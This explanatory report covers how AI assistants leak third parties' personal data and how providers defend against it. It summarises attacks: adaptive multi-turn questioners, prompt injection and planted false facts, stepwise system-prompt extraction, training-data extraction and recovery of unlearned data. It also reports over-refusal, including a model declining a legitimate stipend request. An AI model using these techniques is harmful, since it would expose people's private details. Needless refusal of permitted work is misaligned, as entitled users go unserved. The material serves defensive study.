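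In one conversation, a man posing as an immigration officer asks a woman, played by the model, for her social security number. She asks for an official way to verify his identity. He says she can use a secure portal, which requires the number, and warns that delay threatens her immigration status. She gives him the number. The model asked for verification but had no way to check his identity except through him. The clinic's assistant would also have to rely on the user's word if its software didn't supply a verified account type.

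### A questioner who adapts

The test most relevant to the former partner's case is *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents* (Das, Sandler and Fioretto, 2025), which also circulates as *Beyond Jailbreaking*. In the audit, an assistant received a system prompt containing a task, a person's record, and a label for each item showing whether the assistant could share it. In one scenario, the assistant works for a hospital and answers an insurer's questions about a patient's claim. The patient takes no part in the conversation, so she is a third party in the same sense as Mara. In the other scenario, the assistant uses a job candidate's calendar to arrange an interview.

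A second model played the insurer or interviewer and tried to obtain one forbidden item in up to 100 turns. One version planned several intermediate goals and revised the plan during the conversation. The other, the reactive version, chose a new tactic after each reply. Both kept their questions plausible for the task. Das and colleagues compared them with two earlier methods, one that sends separate questions without remembering the replies and one that holds a conversation. Each percentage in the table covers 20 people, with Qwen 2.5 32B both asking and answering the questions.

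| Forbidden item | Separate questions | Earlier conversational method | Questioner with a plan | Reactive questioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's family medical history | 15% | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| Candidate's confidential meetings | 0% | 0% | 35% | 45% |
| Candidate's other job interviews | 0% | 0% | 55% | 55% |

With only 20 people, the 75% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 53% to 89%. When the other party just wanted to complete the task, the assistant finished within two to five turns and leaked nothing. It also leaked nothing when asked separate questions about the job candidate's calendar. An operator that ran only these easier tests would have found no leakage.

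The leakage rate depends on the questioner's ability as well as on the assistant. The researchers kept the same assistant and changed the model behind the questioner that had a plan. An 8-billion-parameter model obtained the family history in 55% of conversations, the 32-billion-parameter model in 65%, and a 70-billion-parameter model in 90%. Anyone can now use a questioner far stronger than these.

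Das and colleagues also counted leaks in which the assistant never stated the fact. They had the questioner repeatedly guess the patient's mental health condition from varied versions of the conversation, and counted a leak when at least 90% of the guesses were right. The questioner with a plan succeeded for 70% of patients. In one case, the assistant mentioned a prescription for sertraline, an antidepressant, and the questioner correctly inferred depression. For patients with no mental health condition, the questioner wrongly inferred one from general talk about anxiety or depression. Someone who asks about Mara in this way could wrongly conclude that she has a mental illness.

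### Long conversations

As a conversation grows, the rule makes up a smaller share of the text in the context window, so it might lose influence. Some products also shorten older messages to save space. The assistant in the audit kept only the last five exchanges in full and summarized the rest.

Evidence that privacy rules become less effective over a conversation is limited. Sharma and colleagues tested pairs of assistants, each with its own user's memories, in 4,410 combinations of people and tasks. Without a privacy instruction, Qwen3-4B-Thinking leaked 3.1 times as much over six turns as in one. With an instruction to consider the sender, recipient and task before sharing anything, it leaked 1.5 times as much. Qwen3-8B leaked about the same amount at either length, and Llama 3.1 8B leaked about 1.4 times as much over six turns, starting from a low level.

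These totals count everything disclosed at any point, so they would rise even if the rule stayed equally effective throughout. Leakage per turn peaked in the first or second turn for almost every model and then declined, and the privacy instruction kept it lower from the first turn onwards. In the audit, the chance of a leak also peaked, around turns 10 to 20 for the questioner with a plan and at the start for the reactive one. Long conversations in these experiments were riskier mainly because they gave the questioner more chances. Six turns are too few to show what happens after several hundred.

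The operator's other instructions may weaken a privacy rule more than length does. Sharma and colleagues also tested a prompt stressing that the assistant must accomplish its task and share all necessary information. Although the prompt ended with a warning against sharing anything private, leakage was on average 39% higher than with no system prompt. A clinic that tells its assistant to resolve every enquiry at the first attempt could weaken its own privacy rule.

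Models can also disclose a personal detail after the conversation has moved to other subjects. *PrivDrift* (Maldonado Romero, 2026) tested dialogues in which a user mentioned a phone number, email address, social security number or card number, and someone asked for it after as many as six unrelated exchanges. Across 1,000 dialogues with each of three models, at least one of three differently worded requests succeeded in 38.7% to 54.6% of them, and longer gaps did not reliably lower the rate. Urgent requests worked slightly better than neutral ones on two of the models and worse on the third, GPT-OSS-120B.

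The models disclosed phone numbers 46% to 71% of the time, but card numbers at most 4% of the time. These rates matter mainly where people share a session, because repeating a user's own number to that user isn't a disclosure. If a manager looks up an employee's home number at the reception desk and leaves the conversation open, the next person to sit down could probably get it by asking. The difference between phone and card numbers suggests that the models' default caution depends on the kind of number, so a rule needs to mention phone numbers explicitly.

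### Retrieved text and other agents

In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text the model will read, such as a web page, an email or an uploaded document. For example, a patient could upload a referral letter containing a line addressed to the assistant. Only the model's training leads it to treat that line as part of the letter rather than as an instruction. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranked prompt injection first for the third time in a row in its August 2026 list of risks for language-model applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), recorded incidents remain relatively few.

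Planted text can defeat a rule without giving the model an instruction. In another PrivQA experiment, Chen and colleagues told IDEFICS, an open model that reads images, to withhold information about citizens of Japan. It failed 27% of the time. When they wrote a false citizenship on the photographs, it failed 84% to 91% of the time. The model still applied its rule, but to a false fact. Training a model to rank the operator's instructions above a document's doesn't prevent this, because the document contains no competing instruction. IDEFICS is old and small, so these figures are out of date. But a false line in a staff record, such as one naming a patient as Mara's emergency contact, could mislead a newer model for the same reason.

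Seeing another agent disclose personal details can also lead an AI agent to disclose some. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) ran 2,533 agents on three GPT-5 models for 25 simulated days in a forum modelled on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Each agent had a private profile with about 97 details about an invented human owner, and nobody asked the agents to reveal anything. Across about 111,000 posts and replies, agents disclosed a private detail in 12.8% of replies that followed another agent's disclosure, compared with 1.6% of replies that followed a harmless message.

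Priyanshu and colleagues compare this eightfold difference to peer pressure, but some of it probably comes from the subject of the discussion. Leakage ranged from under 2% in forums about memory and agent tools to over 16% in the forum for introductions, so a reply that follows a disclosure is more likely to be in a forum where people are talking about themselves. Still, the result is a reason for care when an assistant joins a conversation in which people are sharing private details. If the clinic's staff have been discussing Mara's treatment in a group chat, the assistant may treat her illness as an acceptable subject and mention it to a colleague who didn't know.

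### Secrets and names in the prompt itself

A rule that names a person and states what the assistant must not reveal about her puts the secret in a text that users can sometimes extract. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes extraction methods that include direct requests, forced repetition, encoded text, and series of questions that look harmless one at a time. In such a series, a user might ask about the assistant's guidelines, then about one of them, and then about its exact wording.

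Checking each question on its own can miss an attempt to extract the system prompt over a series of questions. Nayan and colleagues built a detector that links each question to the most similar earlier one in the session and looks for patterns typical of extraction. They tested it against two automated methods that adjust their questions based on the replies. The detector kept exact matches with the prompt to at most 1% and looser matches to at most 9%, while blocking no more than 3.4% of harmless traffic. It doesn't cover people who spread their questions over several accounts, or instructions hidden in retrieved documents.

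Even a low extraction rate is a problem if the prompt contains names. Suppose the clinic's rule lists three nurses whose working days the assistant must never give out. If the former partner of one nurse extracted the list, he wouldn't learn her working days, but he would learn that she still works there and that the clinic has taken steps to protect her. He may also be able to infer this without seeing the prompt if the assistant discusses every nurse's rota except hers.

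OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* warns that users can almost certainly work out many of a system prompt's rules by trying different messages and observing the replies, without ever seeing the prompt. OWASP advises operators not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control, and to keep passwords, user roles and permission structures out of it. It considers exposure of the text less dangerous than leaving the model to decide who may see what, a decision that software should make in a predictable, auditable way.

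The 2026 list replaces this entry with a broader one, "hidden context exposure". According to SecureFlag, the new entry also covers retrieved documents and descriptions of the tools a model can use, and developers should assume that users can discover all of it.

This advice conflicts with the clinic's rule about recipients, which states who may know what. The rule is still useful, because permission checks outside the model can't control how much it says about a record that the reader may open. But, as with the sentence covering every nurse's working days, the clinic should write the rule assuming that the former partner will read it.

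### How far newer models narrow the gap

Most of the high leakage rates above come from models that are small, old or both. Providers now train their models more heavily to put the operator's instructions first, and some newer models follow privacy rules much better. Priyanshu and colleagues tested this by placing single agents in a frozen copy of their forum, usually with planted posts that made sharing private details look normal. They ran each of seven models 1,000 times, with and without an instruction to keep private information out of posts. The instruction cut GPT-4o's leaking posts and replies by 20%, from 2,624 to 2,102, and GPT-5's by 79%, from 2,296 to 482.

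A model's age doesn't explain all of this. GPT-5-mini is from the same generation as GPT-5, but its leaking messages fell by only 24%, from 2,889 to 2,194. An operator that switches to a cheaper model in the same family could lose most of the benefit. In the conversations that Ebead and colleagues simulated, Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave information to someone who shouldn't have had it 23 times out of 81, compared with 18 for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Neither model had an explicit privacy rule. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign of progress. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to play the characters at all, even when a university employee needed a student's bank details to pay a stipend.

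The best recent results also come from tests without a persistent questioner. GPT-5.5's low leakage rate in MuPPET came from ordinary group chats, and GPT-5's 482 leaking messages came from an agent browsing a forum. Das and colleagues did use a persistent questioner, but against a much weaker model. A current model would probably resist that questioner better, though the questioner could also run on a current model.

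The benefit of a lower leakage rate depends on how often someone can try. If the clinic cuts its rate from 5% to 1% per question, a curious patient who asks about Mara two or three times is about a fifth as likely to succeed. Someone who keeps asking would need 69 questions instead of 14 before a leak became more likely than not, assuming the attempts are independent, but a simple program can send 69 questions in a few minutes. The clinic could limit questions per account, but the former partner could open several accounts, and each refusal may help him choose his next question. A single leak of the nurse's working days could endanger her, so the clinic would do better to keep the rota out of the context window whenever a patient is asking.

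## Training the model to withhold

A system-prompt rule protects third parties only in products whose operator wrote one. Providers also train their models to withhold personal information, so a model with an empty system prompt will still usually decline to give out a stranger's home address. An operator that builds on the model gets this behaviour without extra work but rarely knows exactly what the provider trained the model to refuse.

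### What OpenAI and Anthropic aim for

OpenAI trains its models to follow its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how they should behave. Models should decline requests for people's private or sensitive details, even details that anyone could find online. What counts as private depends partly on context, and models should provide information about public figures that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. OpenAI gives this rule its highest level of authority, called "root", so neither operators nor users can override it.

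That is the version of 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list newer versions from December 2025 and August 2026 but describe no changes related to privacy.

OpenAI illustrates the rule with examples. If a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address, the model should give the office details, and refusing counts as a violation. If the user then asks for her personal mobile number, the model should decline and offer the office number again. In another example, a user who wants to propose a partnership to a fictional company, Acme, asks for the home addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and card details of all its employees. The model should withhold the private details but help the user approach the company some other way, and OpenAI again treats a flat refusal as a violation.

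These examples fit contextual integrity well. A model that followed them would give a patient Mara's work extension but withhold the home number on the old choir flyer. Mara's manager is a harder case because OpenAI makes no explicit exception for someone who needs a home number to arrange cover. The clinic can permit the disclosure in the system prompt, but it can't override a root rule, so the manager gets the number only if the model decides that the number isn't private in this context.

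Another root rule covers material that an operator or user supplies, including files and connected systems. The model should treat private content in this material as confidential unless authorised to share it, and OpenAI encourages operators to mark what the model may share. This gives the clinic some protection if it forgets to write a rule about staff records.

OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully follow the document. The privacy rule had been in place for at least six months when ChatGPT gave Matt Novak his old address and another man's phone number.

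Anthropic relies less on fixed rules. In the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, it mostly explains what Claude should weigh and why. Individual privacy is one of many values Claude should weigh when a request could cause harm, along with others such as access to information. Anthropic keeps absolute prohibitions for a few extreme cases, such as help with biological weapons, and privacy isn't one of them. It wants Claude to care about everyone its actions affect, which includes Mara. But it also lets Claude consider whether information is already freely available, whereas OpenAI tells its models that being online doesn't make private information acceptable to share.

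The two documents give Claude more room than ChatGPT to give the manager Mara's number and to repeat the one on the flyer. But in Novak's test Claude refused and ChatGPT disclosed, so the documents are a poor guide to what the products do.

### The alumni directory

OpenAI makes an exception for content that the user has supplied. In its example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. OpenAI treats refusing this request as a violation. It reasons that the user already has the information, so reformatting it adds little risk, and that ordinary software could do the same job. The model must not add information that the user didn't supply, so looking up everyone's current home address would fall outside the exception.

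If a user is entitled to see a directory, putting its contents in a spreadsheet doesn't tell anyone something they shouldn't know. Without some exception of this kind, an assistant also couldn't summarise an email thread about a cousin's divorce.

The people in the directory gave their numbers so that former classmates could ring them, and a spreadsheet makes it much easier to send all of them advertising or fraudulent messages. The model should also assume that the user has permission to use the file, so it would help someone who had stolen the directory as readily as someone organising a reunion. OpenAI leaves such misuse to its terms of use and to monitoring outside the model, partly because the model often can't tell these users apart. This division is reasonable, but the model's training does not protect the listed people once somebody has uploaded their details.

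The exception doesn't help a patient who asks the clinic's assistant for Mara's number, since the record comes from the clinic.

### How a provider trains the behaviour

The simplest method is to train the model on example requests paired with the replies it should give. Training adjusts the weights to make each token of the desired reply more probable. When a user requests a private person's home number, the desired reply is a refusal. The model learns little from a single wording, so developers add variants in which the user paraphrases the question, writes in another language, claims to be the person's brother or asks the model to confirm a guess. They also need similar requests that the model should answer, such as one for an office number. Otherwise it may learn to refuse any question containing a name and the word "number".

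Preference training uses two replies to the same request, one marked as better by a person or another model. This suits privacy because the replies may differ by only a few words. "Mara can't cover Saturday" is better than "Mara can't cover Saturday because of her treatment", although both answer the question. In a common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the training program adjusts the weights to reduce

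$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $x$ is the text in the context window, $y^+$ is the better reply and $y^-$ is the worse one. $\pi$ is the probability that the model now gives a reply, and $\pi_0$ is that probability before this training. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Reducing the expression makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one.

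In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and receives a score, called a reward, for each. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A simple reward for both completing the task and protecting privacy is

$$R=aU-bL,$$

where $U$ is 1 if the reply gives the user what they are entitled to and 0 otherwise, $L$ is 1 if the reply discloses protected information and 0 otherwise, and $a$ and $b$ are weights that the developer chooses.

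Suppose ten people ask the clinic's assistant for Mara's home number. Eight are entitled to it, but the model can't tell which, so it must either answer all ten or refuse all ten. Each answer to an entitled person scores $a$, each leak scores $-b$, and each refusal scores 0. With $a=b=1$, answering all ten scores $8-2=6$, so training favours answering, and two people get the number who shouldn't. With $a=1$ and $b=9$, answering all ten scores $8-18=-10$, so training favours refusing, and eight entitled people don't get the number. In general, answering scores higher than refusing only when the chance that the person isn't entitled is below $a/(a+b)$, which is 50% with the first weights and 10% with the second.

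Changing the weights reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, the model needs either better information about who is asking, such as a verified account type, or a reply that is useful without the protected fact.

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents*, found the same trade-off when they varied the reward. In their simulations, an assistant holds facts about a third party, some of which it may share, and another agent asks for them. Their method, Contextualized Defense Instructing, leaves the assistant unchanged and trains a small separate model, the instructor, to read the conversation and write advice for the assistant before it acts. When the reward counted only protected facts, the assistant kept 97.4% of them private but shared only 48.0% of the facts it should have shared. When they trained the instructor on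 privacy first and then on a reward that combined privacy and sharing, the assistant protected 94.2% and shared 80.6%. When they used the combined reward from the start, it protected only 45.0% and shared 87.4%.

Wen and colleagues attribute that last result to a noisy signal early in training. The formula may have contributed. Their combined reward is

$$\frac{2n_s}{n_s+n_u+N_s},$$

where $N_s$ is the number of facts the assistant should share, $n_s$ the number of those it did share, and $n_u$ the number of protected facts it disclosed. Suppose a patient should get Mara's job title and work extension but not her diagnosis. An assistant that discloses all three scores $4/5$, or 0.8. One that gives only the job title scores $2/3$, or about 0.67. This reward treats leaving out a work extension as a worse mistake than revealing that Mara has cancer, and a clinic would want the opposite.

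### Training compared with prompting

Wen and colleagues compared the trained instructor with a system prompt that a language model had rewritten to prevent leaks, after studying conversations in which the assistant had leaked information. In 100 new scenarios, a GPT-4.1-mini assistant with no defence kept 36.8% of protected facts private. The rewritten prompt raised this to 85.1% and the instructor to 94.2%. The assistant shared about the same proportion of permitted facts with either defence.

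The difference was larger against a persistent attacker. When Wen and colleagues searched for new tactics against each defence, such as false claims of urgency, authority or consent, the rewritten prompt protected 55.1% of the facts and the instructor protected 79.5%. The prompt had accumulated many prohibitions against tactics that had worked before, but it failed against new ones. The attacks used the same 15 scenarios as the training, so the instructor might do worse in an unfamiliar setting.

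One example suggests that the instructor learned to check whether a task requires the sensitive information requested. In one message, the attacker asks for an event's session times and titles, which the assistant may share, and for a woman's credit score and partly masked home address. Before training, the instructor noted that the credit score and address were sensitive but accepted that the event might require them, and advised the assistant to confirm both. This is the weakness that Ebead and colleagues found, in which a model shares information with the wrong person because the need seems plausible. After training, the instructor checked whether coordinating the event required the credit score and address, and told the assistant to decline.

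The instructor is, in effect, a model trained to write better prompts for another model. It adds advice to the other model's context window. An operator that can't retrain a commercial model could still use an instructor, since the researchers trained theirs on a single graphics card.

In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained the assistant directly. They generated scenarios in which an assistant has to send a message or post something after reading a user's files and emails, and kept only those in which language models had leaked sensitive information. That information belonged to the sender, a third party or several people. They then asked 599 people to compare pairs of replies, mark leaks and missing information, and explain their choices.

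During training, the model wrote four replies to each task. A judge model compared the replies in pairs, using human comments on two earlier replies as a reference. Each reply's reward depended on how well it did against the other three. A model can avoid leaks by writing almost nothing, so the researchers also deducted up to four points from very short replies.

The table shows results for two of the three small models they trained, with GPT-5.5 for comparison. An omission is a reply that leaves out information the task needs, so omissions roughly measure over-refusal.

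| Model | Privacy prompt | Replies that leak | Replies with an omission | Replies with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | No | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | Yes | 71.2% | 40.6% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | No | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | Yes | 36.8% | 48.6% | 31.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, original | No | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, original | Yes | 52.9% | 53.2% | 21.6% |
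| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, trained | No | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, trained | Yes | 17.8% | 55.5% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 14.5% | 17.5% | 70.7% |

A privacy prompt reduced Qwen3-8B's leakage by about 3 percentage points, while training reduced it by 33. Training also made the prompt more effective for Nemotron, where adding it after training reduced leakage by a further 11 points. About two-thirds of the trained models' replies still leaked something, left out something necessary, or both. An operator would do better with GPT-5.5 and a short privacy prompt than with the trained models, although GPT-5.5 was also one of the two judges, which may have helped it. The researchers selected scenarios that cause leaks, so these rates are higher than an operator should expect in ordinary use.

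The choice of reward also affected how often the models left out necessary information. Tamber and colleagues tried a reward model trained on people's preferences and leak labels, but not on their omission labels. With this reward, Nemotron leaked about as often (27.8%) but left out necessary information in 62.4% of replies, compared with 51.2%. They also tested an older method, CI-RL, whose reward checks whether particular strings of text appear in the reply. With CI-RL, Qwen3-8B leaked at nearly the same rate as with the human comments (42.9%) but had more omissions (54.2%). String matching can also miss leaks. In the clinic example, a reward that checks only for "lymphoma" would not penalize a reply that mentions Mara's chemotherapy.

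In *PrivAct*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) used preference training on a chain of small models in which one drafts a reply, another checks it and a third revises it. They scored the final replies, used those scores to rate the earlier steps, and then applied DPO. Any leak makes the score negative, and a helpful reply that leaks scores no better than an unhelpful one that leaks as much. A model therefore can't make up for a leak by being helpful, as it can under $R=aU-bL$ if $b$ is small.

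Cheng and colleagues report that training reduced leakage by up to 12.32 percentage points. The largest reduction was with Mistral 7B, where the trained system leaked in 11.4% of replies, compared with 23.7% for a chain of untrained models that sorted facts into private and public. A separate test compared training with a privacy prompt across six ways of arranging the chain. The trained models leaked in 4.1% to 7.3% of replies and the prompted ones in 6.9% to 11.0%, and the trained models were more helpful in every arrangement. In four of the six, the privacy prompt led to more leaks than no prompt.

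Repeated attempts reduce this advantage. In the arrangement with the lowest leakage, 4.1% of individual replies leaked, but when Cheng and colleagues generated ten replies to each request, at least one leaked in 24.2% of cases. If each reply had leaked independently, the figure would have been about 34%, so the leaks were somewhat concentrated in particular cases.

It is also unclear how well the training carries over to new kinds of task. Cheng and colleagues trained and tested the models on scenarios from one benchmark, then tried them on another, ConfAIde, which includes a test of whether a model keeps a secret someone has told it about. The results on ConfAIde were mixed, although they describe them as an improvement for every model. Mistral 7B's failure rate fell from 95.4% to 80.0% or 83.7%, depending on the trained version, but a small Qwen model's rose from 72.0% to 74.4% or 72.3%.

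Training worked better than prompting in all three studies, but the trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, and small models often follow privacy prompts poorly. Training may have a smaller advantage for large commercial models, which have already been trained extensively and follow prompts better.

### Whether the model knows whose information it is

Training a model to protect third parties does little good if the model can't identify them, and models often failed to do so in IDP-Bench. Hussain and colleagues gave models descriptions of someone about to share a group photo, contact list or similar item. Llama 3.1 70B correctly named the people other than the main subject about 80% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 55% to 59% of the time. Larger models weren't always better, since Qwen2.5 72B scored 61% to 64%, lower than Qwen2.5 14B.

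When asked whether the sharing was appropriate, the same 72B model answered correctly over 90% of the time, apparently without working out who would be affected. But the correct answer was "no" in every scenario, so a model that objected to all sharing would have scored 100%. The high score may partly reflect a general reluctance to share, which would lead to over-refusal at the clinic.

A model that overlooks third parties is also a poor judge of other models' replies. If a judge model misses the cousin in an email thread, it will reward a summary that mentions her divorce, and training will reinforce the leak. Tamber and colleagues measured how far four commercial models agreed on which replies leaked. The average score was 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and it rose to 0.71 when the models were given people's comments on other replies to the same task. People are a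 better guide, but they don't always agree either. Two annotators gave the same answer about a leak 78.4% of the time. The scenarios were invented, so no annotator was the person whose information was at stake.

Even a model that recognises a norm may not follow it. *PrivacyLens*, a 2024 benchmark by Yijia Shao and colleagues, was an early demonstration. It expanded 493 brief descriptions of improper information flows into stories, then simulated an assistant carrying out a task related to each. According to Hussain and colleagues' summary of the results, a model's answers to questions about privacy didn't reliably predict what it did when following a user's instructions, and leading models leaked private information in more than 25% of interactions. Those models are now old, but PrivacyBench and MuPPET found the same gap in newer ones.

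Learning to judge whether Mara's diagnosis is confidential doesn't give a model practice at writing a Saturday rota without mentioning it. This is a good reason to train on whole tasks, as Tamber, Cheng and their colleagues did.

### What the training leaves in place

Refusal training changes how likely the model is to disclose a fact but does not remove the fact from the weights or the context window, so a new wording can still bring it out, as the attacks on the trained instructor did. Cheng and colleagues point out that the fact may also appear in the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

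Further training can also undo this behaviour. Anyone who can download a model's weights can train it to answer questions it used to refuse. An operator could weaken the refusals by accident, for example by training a model on thousands of helpful customer-service replies that never decline a request.

A provider also cannot train a model for every local circumstance. If a nurse had a court order against a former partner, for example, the clinic would still need a system-prompt rule against disclosing the nurse's shifts, or a restriction on who can open the rota.

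A provider can instead try to remove a fact from the model's weights, which is called unlearning. If the choir flyer was in the training data, unlearning might remove Mara's old number.

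## Removing a person's information from the model

Unlearning, which means removing information from a trained model, is only necessary if the model learned that information during training. Before training, the provider can remove a person's information from the data, and during training it can limit how much the model learns from any one page.

### How a phone number gets into the weights

A model learns by predicting the next token of its training text. For each token, the training program measures the error as $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. With most text, the model improves by learning grammar or general facts. But no general rule predicts the digits after "To join the choir, ring Mara Lind on", so the model can only reduce its error there by storing the number.

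One copy of the flyer usually changes the weights too little for the model to reproduce the number later, but the model is much more likely to reproduce it if the training data contains many copies. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022), Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found that models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once.

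A model has memorised a piece of training text if its weights contain enough to reproduce it, and extraction means getting the model to produce that text. To measure memorisation, researchers usually give a model the start of a training passage and check whether it continues word for word. Attackers can sometimes extract text without having the start of the passage. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found an attack that made ChatGPT stop behaving like an assistant and output training text, and 16.9% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information.

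Nasr and colleagues counted anyone's information that happened to come out, so their result is compatible with the finding that models almost never produce a particular person's phone number from related details. Someone who wants Mara's number can get it only if the model has stored the digits and linked them to her name, which is much less likely for a person who appears on one old flyer.

### Cleaning the data before training

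A developer can search the training text for personal information and delete it or replace it with a placeholder. Simple patterns find most email addresses and phone numbers, and a trained classifier can look for names and home addresses. If every copy of a number is gone, the model can't memorise it. No other method in this section offers that guarantee, but the developer can't know whether the search found every copy. *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes finding every sensitive item in web data as practically impossible, because private details are scattered through otherwise harmless text. A sentence about Mara's chemotherapy, for example, has no pattern to search for. A stricter search would also delete numbers that people need, such as the clinic's switchboard.

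Removing duplicate text from the training data is cheaper than filtering out personal information, and it doesn't require the developer to decide what is private. Anthropic lists it among the steps in preparing its training data, in a notice that also covers people who don't use its products. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorised passages about a tenth as often. But deduplication only removes repeated text, so if a choir's flyer, a parish newsletter and a local newspaper each print someone's phone number in different text, all three copies of the number stay in the training data.

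The developers of Apertus 1.0, an open model from Swiss public institutions, went further. According to *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), they removed personal information from the training data, trained the model in a way that suppressed word-for-word memorisation, and respected website owners' requests to keep crawlers out, even for pages collected before the request. Anthropic's crawler also obeys such requests and doesn't open password-protected pages. But only whoever runs the website can make these requests, so the choir's webmaster, not Mara, decides whether a crawler may collect the flyer.

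Removing some people's details from the training data can lead a model to memorise other people's details that it hadn't memorised before, as Borkar and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*. A developer that deletes details on request therefore needs to test whether the model discloses other people's details, as well as those it deleted.

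### Differentially private training

A developer can also limit the influence of every training record, without first deciding which ones are sensitive. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, gives this idea an exact definition. Let $M$ be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two collections of training data that differ in a single record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

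$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

The outcome could be that the model produces Mara's number when asked. Suppose the number has six digits, and a model that never saw the flyer would produce it by luck one time in a million. If $\varepsilon=2$, then $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 7.4, so a model that did see the flyer produces the number at most 7.4 times in a million, plus $\delta$, which developers set close to zero. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a tighter limit. System-prompt rules and refusal training offer no comparable limit. This one holds however the user words the question and whatever else the user knows, because it depends only on how the developer trained the model.

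The usual method calculates separately how each record would change the weights. It shrinks any change above a fixed size, adds the changes together, and adds enough random noise to hide the effect of any one record. The noise also hides some of what the model should learn, so training needs more computation and produces a weaker model. Google's VaultGemma, released in 2025, is one of the largest models trained this way from the start. It has 1 billion parameters, an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 and a $\delta$ of about one in ten billion. Google detected no memorisation when it gave the model the beginnings of training passages, but estimated that the model was about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

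The guarantee also covers only one record at a time. In VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. If $k$ records contain the same fact, the factor in the limit rises from $e^{\varepsilon}$ to $e^{k\varepsilon}$. The table shows how this changes the limit for the six-digit number when $\varepsilon=2$, leaving out $\delta$, which also grows.

| Records containing Mara's number | Highest chance of producing it that the guarantee allows |
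|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007% |
| 3 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 2.2% |
| 7 | No limit |

These are worst cases, and a real model would probably do much better. But once a number has appeared seven times, the guarantee no longer covers it, and a number on several websites can easily appear that often. Google acknowledges that VaultGemma will generally be able to provide a fact that many training sequences contain.

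A developer could treat everything one person has written as a single record, which works for messages typed on people's phones. This protects the writers, but Mara didn't write the newsletter or the newspaper article, so her number would still be in several records. Grouping text by the person mentioned would require finding every mention of her, and a developer that could do that could delete those mentions instead.

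### Unlearning and editing

Retraining a model without a person's data is the only sure way to remove what it learned from that data, provided the developer finds all of the data. Retraining a large commercial model for each removal request would cost far too much. Unlearning is an attempt to get the same result by changing the existing model.

*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts unlearning methods by what they change. Some alter the question before it reaches the model or add examples that steer the model away from the answer. Others change how the system picks each token, for instance by subtracting the scores of a second model that contains the facts to be forgotten. Both kinds leave the information in the original weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the extra step.

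Methods that do change the weights usually train the model to get the unwanted facts wrong. In simplified form, the training program tries to increase

$$\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{z\in D_f}\ell(z)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{z\in D_r}R(z).$$

Here $D_f$ is the set of records to forget and $\ell$ is the model's error on each one. $D_r$ is a sample of other text, $R$ is higher when the model still handles that text well, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight $R$ gets. Without the $R$ term, the model can forget Mara's number by losing the ability to write sentences. Other versions train the model to reply "I don't know", or they disturb its internal representation of the text to be forgotten.

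Model editing finds the weights that seem to connect a name with a fact and changes only those, so that the model gives another answer. It is quicker than retraining, but it can fail in the same way as unlearning. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used editing to delete facts from GPT-J, a small, old model. With a limited number of guesses, they recovered 38% of the facts by reading the model's inner layers and 29% just by asking reworded questions.

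### How forgotten facts come back

Hu and colleagues tested weight-changing methods on 400 invented people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They trained a model to memorise the answers to 6,400 questions about these people, then used five methods to make it unlearn some of the answers. After one method, the model typically answered postcode questions with nonsense. But when the researchers considered only letters and digits and chose the least likely one at each step, they recovered up to 97% of the forgotten postcodes.

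This works because the training pushed each correct character to the bottom of the ranking. If the next digit of Mara's number is 7, a model that had never seen the number would rate all ten digits about equally. A model trained to get the digit wrong rates 7 far below the others, which makes it as easy to identify as if it were at the top.

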